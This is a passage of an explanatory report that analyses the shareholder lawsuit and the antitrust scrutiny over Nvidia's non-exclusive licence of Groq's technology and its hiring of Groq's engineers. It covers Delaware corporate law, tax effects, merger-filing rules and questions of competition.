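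If Nvidia is not a party to the lawsuit, the court is unlikely to cancel the licence, and any money would have to come from the directors, the officer or their insurers. Press accounts report a claimed loss of billions of dollars but don't specify what the plaintiffs want the court to order.

Delaware law separates claims that belong to shareholders from claims that belong to the company. Shareholders who were denied a vote or received too little for their shares can sue directly, often as a class. If the directors harmed the company, for example by causing an unnecessary tax bill, a shareholder can sue on its behalf in a derivative suit, and any recovery normally goes to the company. A derivative plaintiff generally has to remain a shareholder throughout the case.

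金融界 reports that Serebrin and Rubin still hold Groq shares, whereas Law360 calls them former stockholders. If Groq has already cashed out their shares, they could probably still bring the direct claims but would have difficulty with derivative ones.

### The argument

The plaintiffs' case has four steps:

1. The licence and the hiring together transferred substantially all of Groq's value to Nvidia.
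2. That transfer amounted to a sale.
3. A sale of this kind requires a shareholder vote and obliges the directors to seek the best price.
4. The directors provided neither, and they had conflicts of interest.

Some of the facts behind these steps are established, but the accusations against the directors are not.

| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired some of its staff | Confirmed by both companies |
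| Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion in cash | Confirmed by Nvidia's accounts |
| Groq held no shareholder vote | Alleged |
| The directors did not try to get the best price | Alleged |
| The directors had serious conflicts of interest | Alleged |
| Shareholders lost billions of dollars | Alleged; Groq says investors gained |

The plaintiffs say that no court has directly decided whether a licence combined with mass hiring can count as a sale of the company. That is plausible, since large reverse acqui-hires date only from 2024 and most of the older cases concern companies that sold a division or subsidiary. Startup investors also have little reason to sue when they have just made a profit.

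### Whether Groq gave up substantially all of its assets

Section 271 of Delaware's corporation law requires a company to get approval from holders of a majority of its voting shares before it can "sell, lease or exchange" all or substantially all of its property and assets. To decide whether a deal meets that threshold, courts look at how much of its value the company is giving up and whether the deal changes the nature of its business.

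The threshold for requiring a shareholder vote is high. In *Gimbel v. Signal* (1974), the Court of Chancery held that a conglomerate did not need a vote to sell its oil business, which made up 26 percent of its assets. In *Hollinger* (2004), it allowed a newspaper group to sell London's Daily Telegraph, about half of the group by value, without one because a profitable business remained. The court read "substantially all" to mean essentially everything. *Katz v. Bregman* (1981) is more helpful to the plaintiffs because 51 percent of the assets was enough, but later courts have treated it as an outlier.

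A rough calculation puts Groq well above all of these cases. Investors valued the remaining company at $3.5 billion in August 2026, including about $1 billion of new cash. If the cloud business was worth the other $2.5 billion and the licence $17 billion, about 87 percent of Groq's value went to Nvidia. The share in December 2025 may have been higher or lower, because Groq rebuilt its business before the August valuation.

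The plaintiffs also allege that the deal left shareholders with little more than a "shell", Kwon reports. This is an exaggeration, since Groq raised $650 million within six months of the deal, according to Dina, and so still had a business that investors wanted to finance. But the legal test concerns how much the company gave up, and a company can transfer nearly all of its value while keeping a small viable business.

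The defendants' better answer is that most of what Nvidia paid for never belonged to Groq. In its accounts, Nvidia attributes most of the price to the workforce and to future chips, and Groq did not own its engineers. On this view, Groq itself only gave Nvidia permission to use technology that Groq still owns.

With this answer, Groq still has to explain why Nvidia paid it $17 billion if Nvidia wanted only the engineers. A fee of that size suggests that Groq itself had something very valuable to offer. Section 271 also expressly counts goodwill among a company's assets. The plaintiffs could point to the $14.4 billion of goodwill in Nvidia's accounts, although accountants probably use the word more broadly than the statute's drafters did.

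### Whether a licence can be a sale

Even if nearly all of Groq's value went to Nvidia, the plaintiffs have to show that Groq transferred it through a sale, lease or exchange. Nvidia says it did not acquire Groq, according to Barchart's *As Lawmakers Zero In on Nvidia Groq Deal*, and Paul Hastings, the law firm that advised Groq, calls the agreement a licence.

The wording matters because Delaware courts usually respect the legal form that a company chooses. In *Hariton v. Arco* (1963), a company sold all its assets for shares in the buyer, then dissolved and distributed the shares. A shareholder argued that this was in effect a merger and that he should have the rights a merger would give him. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him because the law allowed both a merger and a sale of assets, and the company could choose either. Groq's lawyers can argue that the law also lets a company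 license its technology without a shareholder vote, even when the result resembles a sale.

*Hariton* is an imperfect precedent for the defendants because Arco's shareholders had voted on the sale of assets, which gave them at least one of the protections that the plaintiffs say Groq's shareholders were denied. Delaware's courts can also look past formalities when directors use them to deprive shareholders of their rights. The state's Supreme Court wrote in *Schnell v. Chris-Craft* (1971) that "inequitable action does not become permissible simply because it is legally possible". For that argument, the plaintiffs would need evidence that Groq's directors chose a licence to avoid a vote.

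Groq's charter could matter as much as the statute. Many American startups use a model charter from the National Venture Capital Association, an industry group. It treats a sale, lease or "exclusive license" of substantially all assets as equivalent to selling the company, which triggers payments to investors and often gives them a veto. It does not include non-exclusive licenses. No press account has described what Groq's charter says, but if it follows the model, the word "non-exclusive" may have been meant to avoid those payments and a veto, a purpose unrelated to AMD or OpenAI.

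Groq's directors could probably have won a shareholder vote easily. Delaware allows shareholders to approve a deal in writing without a meeting, and Groq's founder and large investors may have held enough shares to approve it within a day. The directors may have thought a vote unnecessary, or worried that asking for one would suggest that Groq was selling itself. An easy majority would weaken the plaintiffs' case because the defendants could argue that a vote would not have changed the outcome.

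### The duty to seek the best price

The duty to seek the best price comes from *Revlon* (1986), in which Delaware's Supreme Court held that directors selling a company must try to get the highest value reasonably available. Courts normally defer to directors' business judgment, but under *Revlon* they examine whether the directors' process and decision were reasonable. The duty applies mainly when control of a company changes hands or shareholders are cashed out, because those shareholders will have no later chance to get a premium for control.

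The requirement for a shareholder vote and the directors' duty to seek the best price therefore apply under different conditions, and the plaintiffs could win on one and lose on the other. Nvidia did not gain control of Groq, and Groq's shareholders as a group kept ownership of the company. But the directors transferred most of its value in a single deal, mostly for cash. If shareholders could not expect another payment on that scale, the reasoning behind *Revlon* fits their position well.

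Law360 reports that the plaintiffs accuse the directors of having no process for getting the best price. Groq's best defence is the price, which was about two and a half times September's valuation of the whole company. Even the reported interest at $14 billion came from people who wanted to invest in Groq, not buy it. Axios described the resulting payouts as "handsome".

A high price can still be lower than what a competitor would have paid. According to 金融界, the plaintiffs also allege that the payments to some shareholders did not reflect the future growth of Groq's technology or the extra value it would have when combined with Nvidia's products. Nvidia could have afforded more, but *Revlon* does not entitle shareholders to the highest price the buyer could afford, nor does it require an auction if the directors have good reason to believe they are getting the best deal.

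Few companies could have matched Nvidia's offer. Paul Hastings lists 28 lawyers who worked on the agreement, so Groq clearly had legal advice, but that doesn't show that it contacted other buyers. If the case goes far enough for the two sides to exchange documents, board minutes should show what alternatives the directors considered, and might show whether a contract with OpenAI was one of them. The minutes would be much better evidence of that than a single unnamed source.

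### Conflicts of interest on the board

The plaintiffs need to show disloyalty or bad faith, because carelessness is usually not enough. Delaware lets companies adopt a charter clause that shields directors from damages for careless decisions, and most companies have one. Since the 2015 *Cornerstone* decision, courts dismiss a protected director from a damages suit at the start unless the complaint alleges worse than carelessness by that director. For officers, such a clause can cover shareholders' direct claims but not derivative ones.

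金融界 reports that the plaintiffs accuse the board of serious conflicts of interest and say that managers made large profits. Jonathan Ross and Sunny Madra had the most obvious conflict, because they led Groq when it made the deal with Nvidia and they then took jobs at Nvidia, though this does not mean that either of them behaved improperly. The press accounts do not name the former officer who is among the defendants or describe each director's alleged conflict.

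Investors on a startup's board can have a different conflict, because they usually hold preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before holders of common shares, such as employees, receive anything. They may therefore accept a low price that repays them but leaves little for employees. This conflict should have been small at $17 billion. Groq had raised far less than that, so investors would normally do best by taking the same payment per share as everyone else.

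A recent case about another technology startup gives the plaintiffs some encouragement. In *Wei v. Levinson* (2025), shareholders of Zoox, a maker of self-driving taxis, sued its directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery over its sale to Amazon. The result was mixed, according to the text of the opinion in Counsel Stack's *James Wei v. Jesse Levinson*. The court let the disloyalty claim go ahead because the plaintiffs had adequately alleged that more than half of the directors were disloyal, but it did not find that the directors had done anything wrong. Because Amazon had openly bought Zoox, the court did not have to decide whether a licence can be a sale.

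The court is less receptive to such claims when the conflict does not explain the decision. Reed Smith's *Delaware Court of Chancery dismisses 700 million derivative suit* describes a case in which a former chief financial officer blamed the eye-care company Alcon and several directors for derailing a stock market listing. An independent committee had postponed the listing before Alcon took control, and the court dismissed all six counts. The timeline could similarly help Groq's directors if they agreed the licence before anyone discussed jobs at Nvidia.

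The directors may also have a newer defence. Potter Anderson's *2025* explains that a Delaware law of March 2025 changed the safe harbours for transactions in which insiders have a conflict. Broadly, the law protects directors and officers from damages if fully informed directors with no personal interest approved the deal in good faith. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two independent directors must approve or recommend the deal. It is unclear from accounts of the suit whether Groq used such a committee.

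An informed vote by shareholders with no conflict of interest can also protect the directors under the 2025 law. Such a vote could have ended much of this lawsuit early. If Groq held no vote, as the plaintiffs allege, its directors gave up one of their best defences.

### Separate pay for the staff who moved

The plaintiffs argue that the employees who joined Nvidia could accept less for their Groq shares because Nvidia was separately paying them about $3 billion in its own stock. In Downing's summary, they allege that the board kept billions from other shareholders.

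A hypothetical example shows the incentive. Suppose an executive owns 5 percent of a startup and expects to receive 10 percent of the stock the buyer will give to staff. If the buyer moves $1 billion from the purchase price to the staff package, the executive loses $50 million as a shareholder but gains $100 million as an employee. Shareholders who don't work there lose their part of the $1 billion and get nothing in return. The buyer spends the same amount either way, so it has no reason to object.

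Nvidia had an ordinary reason to give the staff stock, which was to keep them. According to Axios's sources, the stock also replaced their unearned Groq shares at the same valuation used for everyone else. An employee who exchanges unearned shares for others of equal value takes nothing from other shareholders.

The number of unearned shares would show whether the exchange was fair. If they made up 15 percent of all Groq shares, then $3 billion was the same price per share as the $17 billion paid for the other 85 percent. If they made up only 5 percent, Nvidia paid more than three times the roughly $0.9 billion they would have brought at the same price per share as the rest. Fifteen percent seems high for unearned shares held by only some of the staff, although founders and executives often receive large grants. Part of any excess could be normal pay for working at Nvidia. Groq's December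 2025 shareholder list would answer the question, but the company has not published it.

### The tax on the licence fee

The plaintiffs also object that the deal's structure created a large tax bill. Nvidia paid the licence fee to Groq, so the fee counted as Groq's income. The plaintiffs allege a tax bill of $3.5 billion, close to the $3.57 billion that Groq would owe on $17 billion at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. Shareholders then owe tax on whatever Groq passes on to them. If Nvidia had bought their shares directly, only the shareholders would have owed tax on the sale.

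| Billions of dollars | Licence fee | Direct sale of shares |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia pays | 17.00 | 17.00 |
| Groq's federal tax at 21 percent | 3.57 | 0 |
| Left for shareholders before their own tax | 13.43 | 17.00 |
| Shareholders' federal tax at 23.8 percent | 3.20 | 4.05 |
| Left for shareholders after tax | 10.23 | 12.95 |

*Simplified: Groq has no deductions and distributes everything, and all shareholders are Americans who pay the top rate on long-term gains and paid nothing for their shares.*

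After shareholders' own taxes, the difference shrinks to about $2.7 billion, because they would have owed more tax on a larger payment. Before any state taxes, Groq's actual tax bill was probably lower than $3.57 billion, because it could deduct some of its past losses. Each $1 billion deducted would save $210 million. Groq could probably also deduct some of what it paid to employees. Selling the technology outright would not have avoided the double tax, since a company also owes tax on its gain when it sells assets.

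The tax claim is hard to reconcile with what Axios reported about the payouts. If Groq's other shareholders received $17 billion, in line with a $20 billion valuation, none of the fee would have been left for the tax, and Groq's own cash could not have covered a bill of more than $3 billion. Either the tax was much smaller than the plaintiffs say, or shareholders received less per share than Axios's sources suggested. Lower payouts would support the complaint that Groq cashed some of them out at too low a price.

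The plaintiffs' figure also assumes that Nvidia would have paid the same $17 billion for the shares. But Nvidia would not normally get its fifteen-year tax deduction from buying shares. If the deduction covers the full $17 billion, it is worth about $2 billion today at an 8 percent discount rate. Nvidia might therefore have offered up to that much less for the shares. The licence would then have cost Groq and its shareholders only about $1.6 billion, before the shareholders' own taxes.

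Buying the shares would also have required a premerger notification and risked delay or a legal challenge. Nvidia had already abandoned a $40 billion purchase of the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators objected. Suppose that a licence would have brought Groq $13.43 billion after corporate tax, that a sale of the shares would have brought $17 billion, and that a failed sale would have left Groq worth its September valuation of $6.9 billion. Trying to sell the shares would then have been the better choice only if it had at least a 65 percent chance of success. Including the cloud business that shareholders kept under the licence would raise that threshold. But if Groq was worth $14 billion on its own, even a failed sale would have left shareholders better off than the licence fee alone. The directors' estimate of that value in December 2025 therefore matters as much to the tax claim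 as the tax rate does.

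## What senators and antitrust authorities are asking

If Nvidia had bought Groq's shares, both companies would have had to notify the US antitrust authorities and wait before closing the deal. Two senators and the Justice Department have asked whether the companies chose a licence to avoid that review. The senators also argue that the deal harmed competition. That is a separate legal issue, because the filing rules can apply even to a harmless deal, and antitrust law can also prohibit deals that companies don't have to report.

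### Which deals companies have to report

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 covers purchases of shares or assets above a threshold, which was $126.4 million in December 2025. Both sides must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, which both enforce antitrust law, and then usually wait 30 days before completing the deal. The authorities can extend the wait by months by asking for more documents. Nvidia's $17 billion in cash was more than 130 times the threshold, so the dispute is about whether Nvidia acquired anything the Act covers.

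A licence can count as an asset. If a patent owner grants an exclusive licence and gives up its own right to use the invention, the authorities treat the licence much like a sale, because the owner has handed over nearly everything that makes the patent valuable. The owner gives up far less with a non-exclusive licence, so the authorities do not normally count it as an acquisition. Hiring a company's employees does not count either, because the company does not own them.

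Large technology companies can therefore get a startup's technology and its best people in two steps, neither of which normally needs a filing. *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mintz, calls this an increasingly common strategy for securing scarce AI talent.

### The rule against avoiding a filing

The Code of Federal Regulations limits this strategy. *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010), 16 CFR 801.90, requires the authorities to disregard any device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding" the Act's requirements and to apply the Act to the substance of the deal. The authorities therefore have to show that the companies wanted to avoid a filing and that the deal would have needed one without the device.

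One such device is a special dividend. If a company worth $150 million pays its owners $30 million just before a sale, the buyer pays only $120 million, which is below the threshold. In 2003 the FTC's staff advised that such dividends were never avoidance devices, but the FTC later withdrew that advice.

To judge a deal's purpose, the FTC looks at whether the companies had other reasons for its structure, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The FTC Explains How It Determines Whether a Transaction Is Structured*. Nvidia could point out that it did not want Groq's cloud business or customers, and that buying shares would have meant taking on Groq's debts and legal risks.

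But Nvidia could also have left all of that behind by buying the patents and chip designs and licensing them back to Groq for its cloud service. That purchase would have required an antitrust filing. Tax does not explain the choice either, since Groq would also have owed tax on its gain from an asset sale. Instead, Nvidia paid $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence, so Groq could grant the same right to AMD. An exclusive licence would have been worth more to Nvidia, but it would probably have required a filing.

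This comparison makes avoidance a plausible motive, though not the only one. A non-exclusive licence may also have spared Groq a shareholder vote or an investor veto. Nvidia may also have had little reason to insist on exclusivity once most of Groq's engineers had agreed to move.

Nvidia could also argue that the licence is real, whatever the motive. In a letter to the FTC's staff, a lawyer recorded the understanding that if a deal's structure is not a sham, the reasons for choosing it do not make it an avoidance device. Groq kept its patents and continued to run its own chips. However, the letter concerned a transfer of shares to a trust, gives only the lawyer's side of the exchange, and is hard to reconcile with a regulation that refers to purpose.

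### Whether the companies filed

Groq did not submit the agreement for review, according to Miami Herald's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal queried by Warren, Blumenthal*, a syndicated report of March 20, 2026. Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, which draws on Bloomberg, also reports that there was no filing. The authorities keep filings confidential, so the public cannot check these reports, but the timing is consistent with them. The companies closed the deal in the month Groq announced it, too soon for a 30-day waiting period unless they had filed in November. Nvidia maintains that it did not acquire Groq, so it presumably saw no need to file.

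### The ban on harmful acquisitions

Section 7 of the Clayton Act prohibits acquisitions of shares or assets whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It applies whether or not the companies had to report the deal in advance, and the authorities can sue years after a deal closes. In 2020 the FTC sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC lost in 2025, after a judge found that Meta by then competed with TikTok and YouTube.

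Like the filing rules, Section 7 applies only to acquisitions, so Nvidia could again argue that it made none. In *United States v. Columbia Pictures* (1960), a federal court held that an exclusive licence to distribute films counted as an acquisition of assets. No court appears to have decided whether a non-exclusive licence combined with mass hiring also counts. If there was no acquisition, the government could still use the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits monopolisation and agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Under that law, the government generally has to prove more than a likely future harm.

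### The senators' letter

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal, both Democrats, wrote to Huang on March 19, 2026. They argue that Nvidia "effectively acquired Groq in all but name" and may have wanted to escape a merger review (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They quote the avoidance rule but replace "the act" with "[antitrust law]", which makes the rule seem broader than it is. Breaking the rule would mean only that the companies should have filed for merger review, not that the deal was anticompetitive.

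The senators' argument about competition starts with Nvidia's roughly 90 percent share of the market for high-end data centre GPUs. They acknowledge that the market for inference chips is "more competitive", but they see Groq as an emerging threat to Nvidia there, now weakened by the loss of key employees. They also describe a pattern of conduct by Nvidia, citing its use of CUDA software to keep customers from switching and earlier antitrust investigations in the United States, the European Union and Britain.

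Some of the evidence that Groq threatened Nvidia is weak. Warren and Blumenthal quote a Groq investor who said customers found its chips faster and cheaper than Nvidia's, and they repeat Groq's claim that its chips are up to ten times as energy-efficient as GPUs. Both the investor and Groq stood to gain from these claims. GPUs also do better than Groq's chips when serving many users at once, so Groq competed with Nvidia mainly on speed for individual users, a smaller market than inference as a whole.

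The senators use OpenAI as their main example of harm. They cite the Reuters report that the deal "shut down" OpenAI's talks with Groq, and continue, "Indeed, OpenAI subsequently agreed to purchase" 3 gigawatts of inference capacity from Nvidia. A press release from Senator Warren's office four days later, *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal is Attempt* (2026), presents this sequence as cause and effect, saying that OpenAI agreed to buy more chips from Nvidia "as a result".

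No public evidence supports that claim. OpenAI and Nvidia had announced plans for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems in September 2025, three months before the Groq deal. The 3 gigawatts are also more than 50 times the total capacity Groq reported in August 2026, so Groq could have supplied only a small part of them. The senators also leave out Cerebras, which had agreed in the meantime to supply OpenAI with 750 megawatts of the kind of computing OpenAI had discussed with Groq.

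Warren and Blumenthal also say the future of Groq's partnership with the US Department of Energy is now in doubt. Groq announced the partnership on December 18, 2025, six days before the Nvidia deal.

They asked Huang to answer by April 3. They wanted to know why Nvidia had licensed the technology and hired the staff instead of buying the company, and whether it had done so to avoid antitrust scrutiny. They also asked for the price terms, a list of everything Nvidia was acquiring or licensing, and the share of Groq's employees it was hiring, with their names and new roles. Full answers would settle several disputes about the deal's terms.

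No written reply has become public. According to the Miami Herald, an Nvidia spokesperson denied that Nvidia had bought Groq and said the startup was still "separate and independent". The spokesperson confirmed the licence and the hiring but did not explain, in the quoted remarks, why Nvidia chose that structure. Two senators cannot force a company to answer on their own, because only a committee or the full Senate can issue a subpoena.

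### The Justice Department investigation

The Justice Department, which can compel answers, was investigating whether Nvidia had structured the deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny, the New York Times reported on September 9, 2026, citing two people familiar with the matter. According to Reuters' account of the Times report, the department opened the inquiry shortly after the December announcement and sent Nvidia a formal request for information. If that timing is right, the investigation began before the senators wrote to Huang, and probably before February 4, when Warren and Blumenthal joined Senator Ron Wyden in asking the authorities to examine such deals.

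According to Techzine, Bloomberg's sources described a wider case, in which the department had been looking into possible antitrust violations by Nvidia since 2024 and had added questions about Groq early in 2026. The two accounts are compatible, and the investigation very likely exists, since both news organisations have their own sources. During the earlier stage, Nvidia denied a Bloomberg report that it had received a subpoena, but it had received a request for information, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies it got subpoena from the U.S. DOJ*. That request, like the one about Groq, may have been a civil investigative demand, which is legally binding.

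Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq* reports that, according to the Times's sources, the department had not reached a conclusion by September and might still clear the companies. The sources thought a fine was possible but that the department was unlikely to try to undo the deal. Undoing it would be difficult because a court could cancel a licence but could not order engineers to return to Groq, and the engineers would keep their knowledge.

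Any fine for failing to file would be tiny for Nvidia. In 2025 the maximum was $53,088 per day of violation, which comes to about $18.4 million from December 24, 2025 to December 5, 2026. At its most recently reported rate of profit, Nvidia earns that in less than 40 minutes. A ruling that the companies should have filed would matter more, because companies planning similar deals would then have to submit to review and wait.

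Nvidia's spokesperson called the Groq story "a prime example of the American system working as designed" to promote innovation and reward entrepreneurs. The spokesperson also defended the right of inventors and workers to pursue new ventures, according to Free Press Journal. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that the spokesperson defended the outcome without addressing whether Nvidia structured the deal to avoid scrutiny. Groq and the Justice Department did not immediately comment.

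Stanciuc expects the case to be hard to prove because antitrust law generally focuses on changes of control, and a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. This objection is too broad, because the buyer of a factory or a patent portfolio may have to file for antitrust review even though the seller remains under its own control. The harder problem is that Groq still owns its patents under the licence and has not obviously sold anything.

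No charge, settlement or decision to close the case had become public by early December 2026. A fine under the filing rules would not show that the deal harmed OpenAI or anyone else, because those rules apply whether or not a deal causes harm. A decision that no filing was necessary would not settle the competition issue.

### How authorities treated similar deals

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on January 16, 2026 that the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires" to make sure they were not attempts to avoid merger review, according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) mentions Groq as a recent example but does not quote Ferguson about Groq. Another FTC commissioner, Mark Meador, spoke of "looking past formal transaction structure",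 according to Proskauer's *FTC Focus Antitrust Spotlight on Acqui-Hires, Noncompetes*.

Antitrust authorities have been investigating deals of this kind since 2024. Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) list several of these inquiries in their letter to the FTC and the Justice Department.

| Deal | Reported value | What the larger company obtained | Known US response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Access to models, most of the staff | FTC investigation into whether the companies avoided review |
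| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | Not given | Technology licence, co-founders and part of the team | Informal FTC inquiry |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | Not given | Technology licence, co-founders | Justice Department investigation |
| Nvidia and Enfabrica, September 2025 | Over $900 million | Technology licence, chief executive | None known |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Non-exclusive licence, most of the engineers | Justice Department investigation |

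No US authority is known to have challenged any of these deals in court. Nvidia and Groq therefore had some reason to expect that theirs would go through, but the lack of a challenge is not approval. Authorities can reopen an investigation they have dropped, and they often do not explain why they took no action.

British and German authorities have both treated a similar deal as a merger. In September 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with the licence and the team's know-how, fell under British merger law. It cleared the deal because Inflection was not a strong competitor. Germany's Federal Cartel Office also considered the arrangement a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the office to have jurisdiction. These decisions do not bind American courts, and American statutes define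 acquisitions differently.

Groq's deal differs from Inflection's in ways that would matter to such a review. Less than a year before its deal, Inflection had raised about $1.3 billion at a $4 billion valuation, according to the US National Association of Attorneys General. Microsoft paid about a sixth of that valuation, which suggests that Inflection's prospects had worsened. Nvidia paid far more than Groq's latest valuation, so it evidently did not regard Groq as a failing startup. Nvidia also had a much larger share of the AI chip market than Microsoft had of the chatbot market.

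Like Groq, Enfabrica is a chip startup that licensed its technology to Nvidia. But Enfabrica made technology for connecting large numbers of AI chips, which complements Nvidia's GPUs, while Groq's chips could replace some of those GPUs.

### Whether the deal harmed competition

Authorities can presume harm from market shares alone if the shares are large enough. Under the US merger guidelines in force in December 2025, one way to reach that point is a combined share above 30 percent and a rise of more than 100 points in the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all companies' market shares. When companies with shares of a and b percent combine, the index rises by

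(a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab.

If Nvidia had 75 percent of the AI chip market, Groq would need more than 0.67 percent for the rise to exceed 100 points. That means sales of more than $1 billion a year. Groq has not published its sales, but Cerebras, its closest competitor, had only about $500 million in revenue in 2025. The presumption therefore probably does not apply.

The conclusion is much the same if the market includes only hardware for very fast inference. Groq was one of a handful of sellers, but Nvidia had no comparable product, so the deal mainly replaced one seller with a much larger one. It left customers with one fewer supplier only if Nvidia would otherwise have developed its own fast inference chip. Nvidia could have afforded to, since it estimated that recreating Groq's technology would cost about $2.5 billion. Customers could then have chosen among Groq, Cerebras and Nvidia.

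Any case against the deal would therefore depend on what Groq was likely to become. In *General Dynamics* (1974), the Supreme Court allowed a merger between coal producers because one had committed most of its reserves to customers, so it was a weaker future competitor than its past sales suggested. The National Association of Attorneys General argues that the same reasoning works in reverse for a startup, whose current sales may understate its future strength. It also cites *Illumina* (2023), in which an appeals court accepted that companies still developing cancer tests were already competitors. A court could likewise consider Groq's next chip, which was probably well into development when Nvidia took the licence.

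To assess a startup's prospects, judges look at its funding, its plans, its customers' opinions and the buyer's internal messages. In the Facebook case, for example, the FTC quoted Mark Zuckerberg as writing that "what we're really buying is time". Nothing comparable from Nvidia has become public. Groq's valuation had more than doubled by September 2025, which suggests that investors expected it to grow. Nvidia also reportedly approached Cerebras, which is consistent with either a search for one fast chip or a plan to control the market.

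OpenAI's talks with Groq matter more to the antitrust argument than how they ended. If Reuters' two sources are right that OpenAI discussed fast chips with Groq, then one of Nvidia's largest customers saw Groq as a possible supplier. That is evidence of competition even if the talks would have failed, because a customer can use one supplier's offer to get a better price from another. Only one source says Nvidia's deal ended the talks, but a court would not need that claim to find that OpenAI had lost a possible supplier.

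OpenAI's conduct also provides the best evidence in Nvidia's favor. OpenAI had already agreed the main terms with Cerebras before the Groq deal, and it also buys AMD's chips and is developing its own with Broadcom, so it is hard to argue that OpenAI has no choice but to buy from Nvidia. OpenAI has not complained publicly about the Groq deal, but this is weak evidence because Nvidia is its main supplier and one of its largest investors.

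AI companies that are too small to finance a supplier, or that can buy less from Cerebras because of OpenAI's contract, had more to lose than OpenAI when Groq stopped developing chips independently. They can now buy or rent Groq's technology from Nvidia or its customers, or use the cloud companies' own chips, but they have less bargaining power.

Nvidia's defenders can also point out that it had LPX racks in full production eight months after taking the licence. Groq would have had to raise billions of dollars and book scarce manufacturing capacity to sell its new chip on a similar scale, and it might have failed. If so, the deal gave customers more fast inference hardware than they would otherwise have had. Groq also kept the legal right to license its technology to Nvidia's competitors, although it has not announced another licensee.

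American courts generally credit such benefits only if the companies could not have achieved them in a less harmful way. Nvidia could have taken the same non-exclusive licence and hired a smaller team to help adapt the design, leaving Groq with enough engineers to develop its own next chip. The $17 billion would also have solved Groq's funding problem. Nvidia would probably have brought LPX to market later under that arrangement, and Groq's founder and engineers might have left anyway. But OpenAI and other customers could have bought the technology from two companies competing on price.
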